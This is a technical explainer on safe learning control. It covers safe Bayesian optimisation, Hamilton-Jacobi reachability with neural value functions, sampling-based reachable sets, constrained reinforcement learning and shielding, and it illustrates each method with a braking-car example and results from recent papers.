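Engineers can guard against a crash by assuming a steeper slope than they expect. If they assumed a slope of 8, they would clear only 1.5 m/s after the first run, so the tests would take longer but the car would not crash. The extra testing seems worthwhile when a run takes a few minutes and a crash would destroy the car, but less so for a chemical plant where each run takes a day.

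SafeOpt is also limited by the number of settings, because it lists every combination of their values. The drone's 10,000 combinations correspond to 100 values for each of two settings, and six settings would give a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant that avoids this listing, but it is meant for moderate numbers of settings. SafeOpt is therefore better suited to tuning a few settings of a finished controller than to training a neural network, and safe exploration during reinforcement learning needs other methods.

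The known safe settings that testing starts from can also depend on the model. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest getting them from a simulator or from experts, but if the simulator is wrong, even the first test may be unsafe. Where possible, it is better to start with settings the plant already uses, since these have at least worked under present conditions.

Finally, the plant must not change unnoticed. In the version of SafeOpt with the full proof, once the algorithm clears a setting, it stays cleared. If the brake pads wear down during the tests, the algorithm will still treat 19 m/s as safe because it was safe on the first day. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow for known influences, such as battery level or weather, by adding them to the surrogate's inputs. The engineers then need a safe setting for each new condition, or the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert. This doesn't help with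 changes that nobody measures, such as hidden damage to an aircraft. The simplest precaution is to occasionally repeat an early run that had a large margin. If the car used to stop 12 m short of the wall from 17 m/s and now stops 8 m short, the engineers should discard the cleared range and start again at a lower speed.

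## How are the states from which failure is unavoidable computed?

When there is no formula like the car's v²/(2a), a computer can calculate the boundary of the safe set from a model of the dynamics and a range for each quantity that experiments leave uncertain. The result is practically exact for small systems, but for larger ones engineers have to accept a looser bound, a probability, or an answer they still need to check.

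### Forward and backward reachable sets

The **forward reachable set** contains every state a system can get to from a given set of starting states. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) defines it one step at a time. The next set consists of f(x) for every state x in the current set, where f is the model that turns one state into the next. Suppose a car starts 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s and decelerates at 4 to 5 m/s² under full braking. After one second, it is 27 to 27.5 m from the wall and travelling at 15 to 16 m/s. Engineers repeat the step until the car stops. If none of the sets overlaps the failure set, braking is safe from this start.

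A forward set covers only one way of driving. The **backward reachable set** contains the states from which the system enters the failure set within a time limit, whatever the controller does. Many papers call it a backward reachable tube because it includes states that lead to failure at any moment up to the limit. If the limit is long enough, it contains exactly the unrecoverable states.

### Giving every state a value

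**Hamilton-Jacobi reachability** finds the backward set by assigning a number V to every state. The present clearance h(s) is the distance from state s to the failure set. For the car, this is the distance to the wall, and it is negative beyond the wall. V(s) is the smallest clearance the system will ever have, starting from s, if the controller always acts as well as possible.

That smallest clearance occurs either now or later. If it occurs now, it is h(s). If it occurs later, it is the value of the next state s′, and the controller can choose the action that makes this value as large as possible. Therefore

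V(s) = min{ h(s), max V(s′) },

where the maximum is over the available actions. If V(s) is zero or more, the state is safe. If V(s) is negative, even the best controller will fail.

At 45 m and 20 m/s, full braking at 5 m/s² stops the car after 40 m, so the smallest clearance is 5 m. If the car coasts for one second first, it is 25 m from the wall and still travelling at 20 m/s. It then needs 40 m to stop, so the value is 25 − 40 = −15 m. V is the smaller of the present clearance, 45 m, and the larger of these two values, 5 m, so V = 5 m. This equals the margin d − v²/(2a).

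The stopping distance isn't known in advance, so the computation starts with V = h and applies the formula repeatedly. Each application covers one more time step. With one-second steps, the value at 45 m falls from 45 to 27.5, 15, 7.5 and 5 m, and then stays at 5. At 38 m it falls from 38 to 20.5, 8, 0.5 and −2 m. A calculation that stops after three seconds would therefore wrongly classify 38 m as safe.

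*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) avoids this error by using only the converged value function, which further steps no longer change. The states where this function is non-negative are those from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. Many of the neural network tests described below cover only about the next second. That may be enough for a very agile drone, but unless the values have converged, "safe" in those results means safe for about one second.

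With ever shorter time steps, the formula turns into a partial differential equation. The equation depends on how fast V changes as the system moves, which is the slope of V multiplied by the motion. For the car, each metre of distance adds 1 m to V, and each extra metre per second of speed costs v/a metres. If the car decelerates at u, V changes at a rate of

−v + (v/a) · u.

Under full braking, u = a and the rate is zero, so the car keeps its margin of 5 m. Coasting at 20 m/s, it loses 20 m of margin per second, which is why the margin dropped from 5 to −15 m. The safest action is the one with the highest rate, so a value function gives engineers a backup controller as well as a boundary.

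### The disturbance as an opponent

The formula so far assumes that the next state depends only on the controller. To include a disturbance w, engineers treat it as an opponent that always makes the worst choice:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over u of min over w of V(s′) }.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. The order matters because the opponent chooses w after the controller has chosen u. If the opponent can set the car's braking to anything between 4 and 5 m/s² at each step, it always chooses 4, so the value at 45 m falls to 45 − 50 = −5 m and the state is unrecoverable.

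The opponent can also be another vehicle. In Air3D, a standard test problem, one aircraft tries to hit another, and both can turn only at a limited rate. The state consists of the pursuer's position and heading relative to the other aircraft. According to *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), the states with a value of zero or more form the largest set from which a controller can keep the system safe against worst-case disturbances for the time considered.

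The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X gets its tables from a similar backward calculation, but that calculation averages over possible futures, weighted by their probability. A small risk of collision can therefore be acceptable if avoiding it would cause many unnecessary alerts. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, by contrast, a single possible collision makes the value negative, however unlikely it is.

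### What a grid costs

The standard solvers store V at the points of a grid and interpolate between them. With 100 points per dimension, the car's two variables need 10,000 points. Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026) point out in *HJ-Gauss* that six variables need 100⁶, or a trillion. At eight bytes per point, that is 8 terabytes for a single time step. A detailed drone model with 13 variables would need 10²⁶ points.

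*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) puts the practical limit for grid methods at about six dimensions. Engineers can sometimes stay below the limit by describing the problem with fewer variables. Two aircraft together have six variables, but only their relative position and heading matter for a collision, so three are enough. When no such simplification exists, engineers have to give up the grid and accept a less certain result.

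| Method | What the computer works with | Guarantee, if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | V at every grid point | The exact set, up to the resolution of the grid |
| Set propagation | One simple shape per time step | An outer bound on the states the system can reach |
| Sampled reachable set | The end states of simulated runs | With stated confidence, the set misses at most a stated share of runs |
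| Neural value function | A network that approximates V | None until someone checks it |
| Neural value function with a sampled check | The network and a correction | With stated confidence, at most a stated share of the set is unsafe |

### Enclosing the reachable states in simple shapes

Set propagation calculates forward sets without a grid by enclosing them in shapes that are easy to store. A common choice is the **zonotope**, which consists of a centre c and several arrows g₁, g₂ and so on. It contains every point

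c + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …, with each λ between −1 and 1.

A zonotope is described by a centre and a set of arrows. Two arrows in a plane give a parallelogram. A linear model turns one zonotope into another, so the computer only has to update the centre and the arrows, and add another arrow for a disturbance.

Suppose the car starts 59 to 61 m from the wall at 19 to 21 m/s, and full braking delivers 4 to 5 m/s². The centre is (60, 20), and the arrows are (1, 0) for distance and (0, 1) for speed. After one second, the centre is at (42.25, 15.5). The distance arrow is still (1, 0), but the speed arrow is now (−1, 1), because a car that starts 1 m/s faster is also 1 m closer to the wall. Uncertain braking adds the arrow (0.25, −0.5). Ignoring signs, the first numbers of the arrows add up to 2.25, so the car is 42.25 ± 2.25 m from the wall. Three arrows describe every combination of starting state and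 braking, and the method works the same way with 50 variables.

The shape must contain the whole true set. If it doesn't overlap the failure set, the system can't reach failure. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach any state in the overlap. Inconclusive results are common with nonlinear models. The usual method replaces the model with a linear one at each step and enlarges the shape by the largest possible error. These enlargements accumulate, and a larger shape also makes the next linear approximation less accurate. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, warn that the resulting sets can be far too conservative, especially with disturbances. Set propagation is therefore best suited to nearly linear systems or short periods. Engineers also use it to check a plant together with a fixed neural network.

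### Sampling the reachable states

Simulating many random starting states and drawing a shape around the end states is easier still. It works with any simulator, and the number of runs for the usual guarantee doesn't depend on the number of state variables. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, give the formula

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + k),

where ε is the share of future runs that may fall outside the bound, β is the chance that the sample was misleading, and k is how many numbers the engineers fit to the data. To fit one number with ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, they need 1,582 runs, whether the system has two variables or 200.

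This guarantee counts runs and ignores how far outside the bound they end. Suppose one starting state in 1,000 leads over a patch of ice, where the car slides 60 m further than in any other run. A set that omits all of these runs still satisfies a guarantee to miss at most 1%, although it omits exactly the runs that end in a crash. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, calculated how many runs are necessary to rule out such gaps, so that every reachable state is within a distance r of the estimated set and the estimate extends no further than r beyond the true set. For some systems, any method that uses independent samples needs at least

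N = (e^(LT) · R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

runs. Here n is the number of state variables, R is the radius of the starting set, T is the time simulated, L limits how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Suppose r is a tenth of R, δ is 5% and LT is 1, so that gaps between trajectories can grow by a factor of 2.7. The minimum is then about 210 runs for two variables, 7 million for six and 600 million million for 13.

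Sampling therefore avoids the computation a grid requires only if engineers accept the weaker guarantee. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues also tried using earlier results to choose each new starting state. This reduced the error for a given number of runs, but the computation required still rose steeply with the number of variables.

### Training a neural network to solve the equation

In DeepReach, Bansal and Tomlin replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V. Correct values to train it on would have had to come from a grid, so their program instead picks random states and times, measures how badly the network violates the differential equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. The correct value is known at the final moment, when V = h, so training starts there and gradually extends to earlier times. The equation contains the slopes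 of V, which common networks represent poorly, so Bansal and Tomlin built theirs from sine functions. They demonstrated DeepReach on a nine-variable problem in which three vehicles avoid each other and a ten-variable problem in which two cars pass through a narrow gap.

A small violation of the equation doesn't guarantee a small error in V. Feng, Qiu and Bansal showed this with a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling. The problem has three variables (height, speed and motor strength), so it can be solved on a grid. Only 26% of the state space is safe, but DeepReach classified almost all of it as safe. Lee, Lee and colleagues later tested DeepReach on the same problem in *Contract2Reach* (2026), and 81% of the states that DeepReach classified as safe led to a failure.

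Feng, Qiu and Bansal solved this problem by also training the network on approximate values of V. From a random starting state, their program simulates 100 variations of a control sequence, keeps the one with the largest minimum clearance, and repeats this ten times. The best possible controller does at least as well, so the result is a lower bound on V, apart from small errors due to the time steps. For the drone, 300 starting states were enough, and simulating them took about one second. The mean squared error fell from 7.81 to 0.009. A network trained on 10 million such values without the equation had an error of 0.41, so the method needs both the values and the equation.

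### Making the errors fall on the safe side

If a network's value is too low, the network can mark safe states as unsafe, but if it is too high, it can lead the controller into an unrecoverable state. DeepReach's training penalises both errors equally. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changed the training to target a value slightly below the true value, V. If a network satisfied the shifted equation exactly, its value would lie between V − ετ and V, where τ is the time considered and engineers choose ε. For the car at 45 m, with ε = 0.5 m per second and τ = 4 seconds, it would lie between 3 and 5 m. The network would then mark every truly unsafe state as unsafe.

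The proof applies to the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates. On four test systems with up to 13 variables, ConDR violated the required inequalities at 1 to 3% of sampled points, compared with 25 to 52% for DeepReach and a related method. In a six-variable version of the aircraft pursuit, ConDR missed 0.06% of the unsafe states and DeepReach missed 1.2%, but ConDR rejected 0.65% of the safe states, about twice as many as DeepReach.

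Givens and colleagues also used the networks to determine when the pursued aircraft had to evade. All runs started from states known to be safe. In Air3D, with a simple pursuer, 4.6% of the runs with DeepReach and none with ConDR ended in a collision. In the six-variable version with a stronger pursuer, the rates were 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR. ConDR's 7.8% is high for a network that labels almost every unsafe state correctly. One possible reason is that the evasive action depends on the slope of V, which can be wrong even where the sign of V is right.

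The shift also gives some protection against an inaccurate model. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the network assumed. The collision rate stayed about the same until the speed error was roughly as large as ε, so a network with ε = 0.05 tolerated errors of about 5%. A larger ε makes the safe set smaller, so the model's error is worth measuring before choosing ε.

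### Finding the boundary in many dimensions

Random training points, like random operating points of a power grid, seldom fall near the boundary. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, generate training points from trajectories that touch the edge of the failure set without crossing it. The program finds possible points of contact and runs the system backwards in time from each. For the car, the point of contact is standing still at the wall. Under full braking, the car was 2.5 m away at 5 m/s one second before it stopped, 10 m away at 10 m/s two seconds before, and 40 m away at 20 m/s four seconds before. These states all lie on the boundary, where the distance to the wall is v²/(2a). In tests of a car driven at the limit of its grip, the extra points made training converge faster and reduced failures.

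Feng, Sahin and colleagues train the controller without using slopes. In many systems, the safest action is always an extreme one, such as full braking or none. Their program therefore tries the highest and lowest setting of each control, compares the values of the resulting states and trains the controller to choose the better setting. It also divides time into windows and trains a separate network for each, starting with the last. It finishes and freezes each network before using it to train the one for the preceding window. This prevents later training from spoiling finished networks, although any error in a frozen network carries over to the networks for earlier windows.

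They tested the method on problems with up to 80 variables. The largest was an artificial network of one uncontrolled variable and 79 controlled ones, where the task was to reach a target. The method wrongly predicted success for 2.1% of the states that fail. This network splits into small parts, which is how its exact solution is known, so a power grid with 80 closely linked variables could be much harder. A problem with fewer variables can also be harder, as Feng, Qiu and Bansal found when a racing car with seven variables needed more data and training time than a drone with 13.

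Average scores can also hide errors at the boundary. In a 40-variable version of the artificial network, Lee and colleagues compared several methods on 100 two-dimensional cross-sections. The method of Feng, Qiu and Bansal had the best overall score, and only 0.25% of the states it accepted were wrong. But it drew the wrong number of boundary curves in 72 cross-sections, including nine where it drew none. These cross-sections make up a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space, so the errors hardly affect the average. Lee and colleagues' own method drew the wrong number of curves in 27 cross-sections, but 3% of the states it accepted were wrong. Neither result would be good enough for a controller operating close to the boundary.

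### Checking a learned value function

A learned value function therefore gives only a candidate safe set. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) describes how to check it. Engineers draw N random states from the set, simulate each one under the controller that the value function implies, and count the failures. If no run fails, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 3/N of the set is unsafe. Simulations take little compute, so engineers can run enough of them to be much more confident. If they accept only a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the bound is wrong, it becomes about 37/N, so 37,000 runs without a failure show that at most about 0.1% of the set is unsafe.

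If too many runs fail, the engineers raise the learned value that a state must exceed to be accepted, for example from 0 to 2 m, and check the smaller set. An earlier method accepted only sets with no failures in the sample, so a few bad states could force it to discard a large region. Lin and Bansal allow some failures and calculate a correspondingly weaker guarantee. In the problem with three vehicles, lowering the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the verified set from 56% to 81% of the state space, but the share of the set that may be unsafe grew 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%.

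The loss from checking depends mainly on how good the network is. For the drone between floor and ceiling, the verified safe set from Feng, Qiu and Bansal's network covered 24.62% of the state space at a safety level of 99.9%. The true set covers 26.22%, so the loss was about 6%. For a 13-variable drone that had to avoid a cylinder, the verified set covered 94% of the state space, compared with 71% for plain DeepReach. Feng, Sahin and colleagues used a safety level of 99%. In the narrow-gap problem, where both cars also had to reach their goals, checking reduced the set from 4.99% to 3.76% of the state space, a loss of a quarter. For a drone at a gate, the set shrank only from 3.73% to 3.65%. These sets are small because failure is unavoidable from most random starting states, such as one where a car is speeding towards an obstacle.

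In the same gate problem, a network trained by reinforcement learning classified 68% of the state space as safe, but the check could not verify any of it. An unchecked value function may therefore be useless even if its safe set is large.

The guarantee is an average over states drawn at random from the set, but a controller doesn't visit states at random. Suppose 0.1% of a verified set is unsafe, and all the unsafe states are in the 1% of the set nearest the boundary. One state in ten near the boundary is then unsafe, and a controller trained for speed may spend much of its time there. Engineers can reduce this problem by drawing more test states near the boundary or from the new controller's own simulated runs. The check also can't reveal errors in the simulator. If the simulation includes a disturbance, engineers have to choose how it behaves, and the set will look safer than it is if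 the disturbance they choose is less harmful than the worst case.

### Are worst-case sets too cautious to be useful?

A car 45 m from the wall on a dry road can travel at up to 21 m/s and still stop. If the engineers let the opponent choose ice, with a deceleration of 1 m/s², the limit falls to 9.5 m/s and applies even on a summer day. A grid operator who assumed the worst possible combination of demand, weather and failures might find no safe operating point at all. Critics object that worst-case sets forbid too much to be usable.

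Part of this caution comes from the calculation rather than the disturbance. A worst-case proof may have to assume, for example, that two neighbouring trajectories separate at the highest possible rate at every step. If the gap can double in one step, the proof must allow for a gap 1,024 times as large after ten steps, even if real trajectories stay close together. Smith and colleagues instead simulate pairs of neighbouring starting states and use the largest gap they observe. This gives a first safe set with a stated probability. While the system is running, their program picks the nearest point on the boundary of this set, simulates random states in a region around it and shrinks that region until a fresh batch contains no failures. The system can then use safe states that the first calculation excluded. In simulated drone races, this increased the share of successful overtaking manoeuvres.

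Better training can also reduce this kind of caution. When Givens and colleagues adjusted all the networks to miss the same share of unsafe states, ConDR's unsafe set was slightly smaller than DeepReach's in Air3D and nearly the same size in the six-variable version. ConDR's advantage in Air3D therefore came partly from a better-placed boundary, although at its normal setting it rejected slightly more of the safe states than DeepReach did (0.71% compared with 0.59%).

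The rest of the caution comes from modelling the disturbance as an opponent that chooses the worst response to each of the controller's actions. Rain, for example, doesn't respond to the controller. For disturbances like this, engineers can replace the worst case with a range that covers, say, 99.9% of the measurements. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) takes a similar approach, combining an existing model with a small dataset to calculate a set of states that is safe with a stated probability.

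This reply to the critics is convincing for disturbances that are random and well measured, but a small probability can still mean many accidents. If 0.1% of the starting states in a verified set are unsafe and a fleet makes 1,000 trips a day from random states in it, the guarantee allows an average of one failure a day. The probabilities also hold only if future conditions resemble the measured ones, and an attacker can make sure they don't. It therefore seems best to keep assuming the worst case for attackers, for other vehicles whose behaviour nobody can predict, and for catastrophic failures.

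Engineers also don't have to choose one level of caution in advance. Feng, Sahin and colleagues trained a network for a model racing car with the strength of the disturbance, from 0 to 0.3, as an additional input. The same network can then provide a larger safe set for good conditions than for bad ones. They used 0.1 in simulation and 0.2 on the physical car, where the model was less accurate and commands arrived about 50 milliseconds late.

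## How can a controller be trained to respect known limits?

Once engineers have calculated a safe set, they can use it to train the controller. If they only subtract points from the reward for every failure, which seems the easiest way, the controller can still learn to risk failure for a higher reward. Suppose a car earns one point for each second it saves on the way to a wall and loses 1,000 points for a crash. Braking later saves half a second per trip and causes one crash in 10,000 trips. The car gains 0.5 points per trip and loses an average of 0.1, so training favours the later braking point. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the average loss would be 1 point and training would no longer favour this braking point, but it would still favour one that saves as much time and causes one crash in 100,000 trips.

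A very large penalty can teach the controller to do nothing, because a car can avoid penalties by never moving. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the highest penalty weight at which the controller still earned more than 75% of the reward it earned without a penalty. That weight was 1 in one simulated environment, 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two, so a weight that suits one task can be too large for another.

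Rare failures may also never occur in training. If braking at a certain point causes one crash in 10,000 trips, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 training trips include no crash. In that case, the size of the penalty for crashing makes no difference.

### A budget for failures

A **constrained Markov decision process** separates the limit from the reward. Each step has a reward and a cost c, which could be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the controller with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

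E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where E is the average over many runs and d is the budget. If a crash ends the run, d = 0.01 means that at most 1% of runs may crash.

The **Lagrangian method** turns the budget back into a penalty but adjusts the penalty during training. With J for the average reward and C for the average cost, the controller maximises

J − λ(C − d).

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. After each round of training, the program changes it to

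max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With d = 0.01 and η = 1,000, a round in which 3% of runs crash raises the penalty by 20 points. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) cites a proof that, under mild conditions, the best multiplier gives the same optimal reward as the original constraint. The difficulty is finding that multiplier.

The multiplier rises as long as crashes exceed the budget, so it is highest when the controller finally meets the budget. The controller then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls and the crashes return. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control loop, with crashes as the measured quantity and the multiplier as the correction. The classic update reacts only to the running total of the error. Later versions also use the present error and its rate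 of change, as cruise control does, which dampens the swings.

Random variation in the number of crashes also affects the multiplier. Suppose the limit is a 1% crash rate and the controller's true rate is exactly 1%. With 100 runs per round, about 37% of rounds will have no crashes, and the program will lower the penalty after each of them even though the controller is already at the limit.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, instead limits each update to a small change that should keep the controller's expected cost within the budget. Researchers still compare other methods against it.

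All these methods limit an average, which suits quantities that add up gradually, such as wear or minutes of overheating. But a budget of 0.01 failures per run permits about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. Setting the budget d to zero doesn't solve this in practice, because C − d can then never be negative. The Lagrangian multiplier therefore rises with every crash and never falls.

A single multiplier also gives the limit the same weight in every state. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes a method for self-driving cars that learns a separate multiplier for each state. In theory, the multiplier is zero where the limit doesn't matter, finite on the boundary of the safe set and infinite where no action can satisfy the limit. For the car at 20 m/s, it would be zero at 100 m, finite at 40 m and infinite at 38 m. The multipliers thus map the critical states, but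 the learner has to discover them by trial and error. Engineers who already have such a map can use it to block unsafe actions directly.

### Choosing only among allowed actions

A **shield** blocks actions that could lead out of the safe set. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), engineers compute the shield beforehand from the safety requirements and a simplified model of the plant. At each step, the shield provides a list of safe actions and the learner chooses one of them. If Ω is the safe set, the list for a state s is

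A(s) = {a : every state that can follow s under action a is in Ω}.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road and its controller acts ten times a second. At 42 m from the wall, the car may coast, because it will be 40 m away at the next step and can still just stop, but it may not accelerate. At 41 m it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m full braking is the only action allowed. The list of allowed actions is never empty inside the safe set, because every state there has at least one action that keeps the car inside.

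If the actions are continuous, such as a braking force, the shield can replace a forbidden action instead of listing the allowed ones. The replacement can be a backup controller's action or the nearest allowed action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares several such variants.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a shield need not reduce performance. A shield that blocks only actions leading out of the largest safe set still allows every safe controller and makes any other controller safe. The best controller behind the shield therefore performs as well as the best safe controller. The proof assumes that the shield is exact, the plant doesn't change, every run starts in the safe set and training converges.

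The same paper tests approximate shields in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. In one task, a car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square of walls. The car's sensors supply more than 40 numbers, too many for an exact calculation, so the shields used neural networks. One shield relied on a learned value function and allowed some violations. The other simulated the backup controller after each proposed action and accepted the action only if the car came safely to a stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. CPO had the most violations of any method in the first task and the second most in the other. Both shielded learners earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones.

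Without a safe set, engineers can have a program learn how risky a longer manoeuvre is. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated vehicle in a city. An existing shield rated the safety of single moves, and their program learned the probability that a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next intersection, would end safely. On one map, the vehicle had a 30% chance of repeating its last move, so an attempt to turn away from a nearby pedestrian could fail. On a larger map without this inertia, the method caused 87% fewer violations than the same learner without a shield and 83% fewer than a Lagrangian version. When the program learned the probabilities before training the controller, there were almost no violations. Ascari and colleagues assumed that the safety rules were correct and the sensors were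 perfect.

### Shields that accept a small risk

A shield that requires every possible next state to be safe can block too many actions. If a gust could bring down a drone once in a billion flights, such a shield would never let it take off. Many shields therefore allow actions whose risk is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a small grid world where the learner could slip into lava. Both shields allowed only a few violations, while an unshielded learner kept slipping into the lava throughout training, even after it was earning a reasonable reward.

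But small risks add up. If each action has a 0.1% chance of failure, a controller that takes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of failing. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out that shields with a risk threshold for each action don't guarantee anything about the total risk. They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can keep the total risk below a limit without interfering with some safe controllers.

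The proof uses a small example. Suppose a coin toss sends a vehicle to one of two junctions. Each junction has a safe road and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the permitted crash probability is 50%. A controller that takes the shortcut only at the left junction is within the limit, and so is one that takes it only at the right. A shield that leaves both controllers alone has to allow both shortcuts, so it also allows a controller that takes the shortcut at whichever junction it reaches and always crashes. The shield only has information about what the controller does at that junction, not what it would have done at the other.

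Engineers can design the shield for the worst-case behavior of the other junction, but in Heck and colleagues' tests such a shield was no more permissive than a classical one. They also built shields step by step from logged sequences of states and actions. These shields are safe and become more permissive as the log grows, though they can require very large logs.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by making the controller plan its risks in advance. The controller starts with a budget for the probability of failure. Each time it chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to each state that may follow, and the expected budget after the action must not exceed the budget before it. At the junctions, the controller could assign a budget of 100% to the left and 0% to the right, or the reverse, but not 100% to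 both.

Their shield also allows for uncertain probabilities. Engineers sample each action in each state many times and calculate an interval for the probability of every outcome. The shield then calculates the risk from the worst values in these intervals. Suppose the budget is 1%, one possible outcome of an action is a state with an unavoidable 8% risk of failure, and all other outcomes are harmless. If 10 of 100 samples led to the risky state, the estimated risk is 0.8%, and a shield that used only this estimate would allow the action. But the 95% interval for reaching the risky state extends to 17.6%, which makes the worst-case risk 1.4%, so their shield blocks the action. With 100 of 1,000 samples, the interval extends only to 12.0%, the worst-case risk is 0.96%, and their shield allows the action.

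Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, and set the confidence level for the whole model at 95%. The robust shields always met the required safety level. Shields based on plain estimates often earned high rewards, but often fell below that level when the sample size was small or medium. With very few samples, the intervals for one Pacman version were so wide that no robust shield existed.

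Each safety measurement used only 15 runs, too few to detect a small failure rate, so the main evidence that these shields are safe is the proof. The proof requires samples from every relevant state. A simulator can supply these, but engineers would not put a real plant into its dangerous states thousands of times to collect them. Even many samples can't show that an outcome never happens, so engineers must either know which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for each.

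### Shields that learn the plant's behaviour

If the plant's equations are unknown, engineers may still have a simple backup controller and a small region where that controller is known to keep the plant safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends such a region with a Gaussian process, the type of surrogate that SafeOpt uses to explore a real plant safely. The surrogate predicts the plant's next state and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

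Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the learner acted once and the backup controller then took over. For each later step, it calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. It permits the action only if all the ellipsoids stay within the limits and the last one lies inside the known region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. The learner can therefore take the system out of the known region as long as the backup controller can probably bring it back.

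Goodall and Belardinelli compared this shield with CPO and a Lagrangian method on ten simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, driving up a hill and steering around obstacles. At the end of training, the shielded controller had no violations in any task. CPO had violations in eight tasks, where its safety probability was between 90% and 99.5%. The Lagrangian method was safe in one task, but in four others it violated the limits in every run. The shield had an advantage in this comparison because it started with a backup controller and the other two methods did not.

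Enforcing safety sometimes greatly reduced the reward. When the cart had to move at a target speed while balancing the pole, the shielded controller scored 31, compared with 152 for CPO, which was safe in 98% of runs. The shield also allowed some violations early in training, before the surrogate had enough data, and those are the violations that matter most on a real machine.

The largest test was a one-legged hopping robot with 11 variables. The shield kept it perfectly safe, but only by intervening at every step, because the region in which the backup controller was known to work was too small. The learned controller therefore never acted. The proven guarantee was also weaker than the measured result. A tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 per step adds up to 10% over 1,000 steps, so the proof guarantees only a 90% chance of staying safe for that long.

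### Training from critical states

Knowing the boundary also helps engineers choose where training runs start. If runs start at 20 m/s and a random distance between 40 and 240 m, only one in 100 starts with a margin below 2 m. To start more runs near the boundary, engineers can pick a random speed v, calculate the stopping distance v²/(2a) and add a small random margin. For systems without a formula, they can take starting states from the directed walks used for power grids or from trajectories calculated backwards from the failure set.

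Training runs that start outside the safe set can't teach the controller to avoid failure, because from there it can only learn to crash less severely. Only some runs should start near the boundary, because the controller also needs practice in ordinary operation, where it will spend most of its time. Those near-boundary runs should take place in a simulator, since an untrained controller's first mistake 1 m from the boundary would wreck a real car.

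Engineers can also vary the simulator's parameters within their measured range, so that the controller doesn't rely on one exact value. Suppose the car's maximum deceleration is between 4.5 and 5.1 m/s² and each training run uses a random value from this range. A controller that starts to brake 42 m from the wall at 20 m/s crashes in 44% of runs, and at 44 m it still crashes in 8%. Training with a crash penalty pushes the braking point towards 44.4 m, where even the weakest brakes stop the car in time. But it may stop short of that point if the expected penalty for the remaining crashes is smaller than the reward for the time saved. A shield calculated for 4.5 m/s² makes the car brake by 44.4 m, whatever the rewards are.

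A third option is to train a separate **recovery policy**, a controller whose only task is to avoid failure. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train one alongside the controller for the main task. The recovery policy receives a penalty of 1 for a failure, however late it happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning discounts later penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 100 steps away counts for only 37% of an immediate one, so a policy can reduce its penalty by delaying a crash instead of preventing it. Without the discount, the expected penalty is the probability of failure. The shield permits an action if the recovery policy could still keep that probability below a threshold afterwards.

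The safety guarantee depends on how much engineers know about the system beforehand. With an exact model, the shield works from the first step of training. If the program estimates the model from data, the guarantee is statistical. Without a model, the program learns the risk directly from failures, and its estimates become correct only in the long run. A learned recovery policy therefore can't protect a real plant early in its training, and engineers should train it in a simulator first.

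### Comparing the methods

| Method | What engineers need | Guarantee during training | Guarantee afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | A penalty weight | None | None |
| Lagrangian method | A cost and a budget | None | Average cost near the budget, if training converged |
| CPO | A cost and a budget | Expected cost near the budget, within the accuracy of its estimates | The same |
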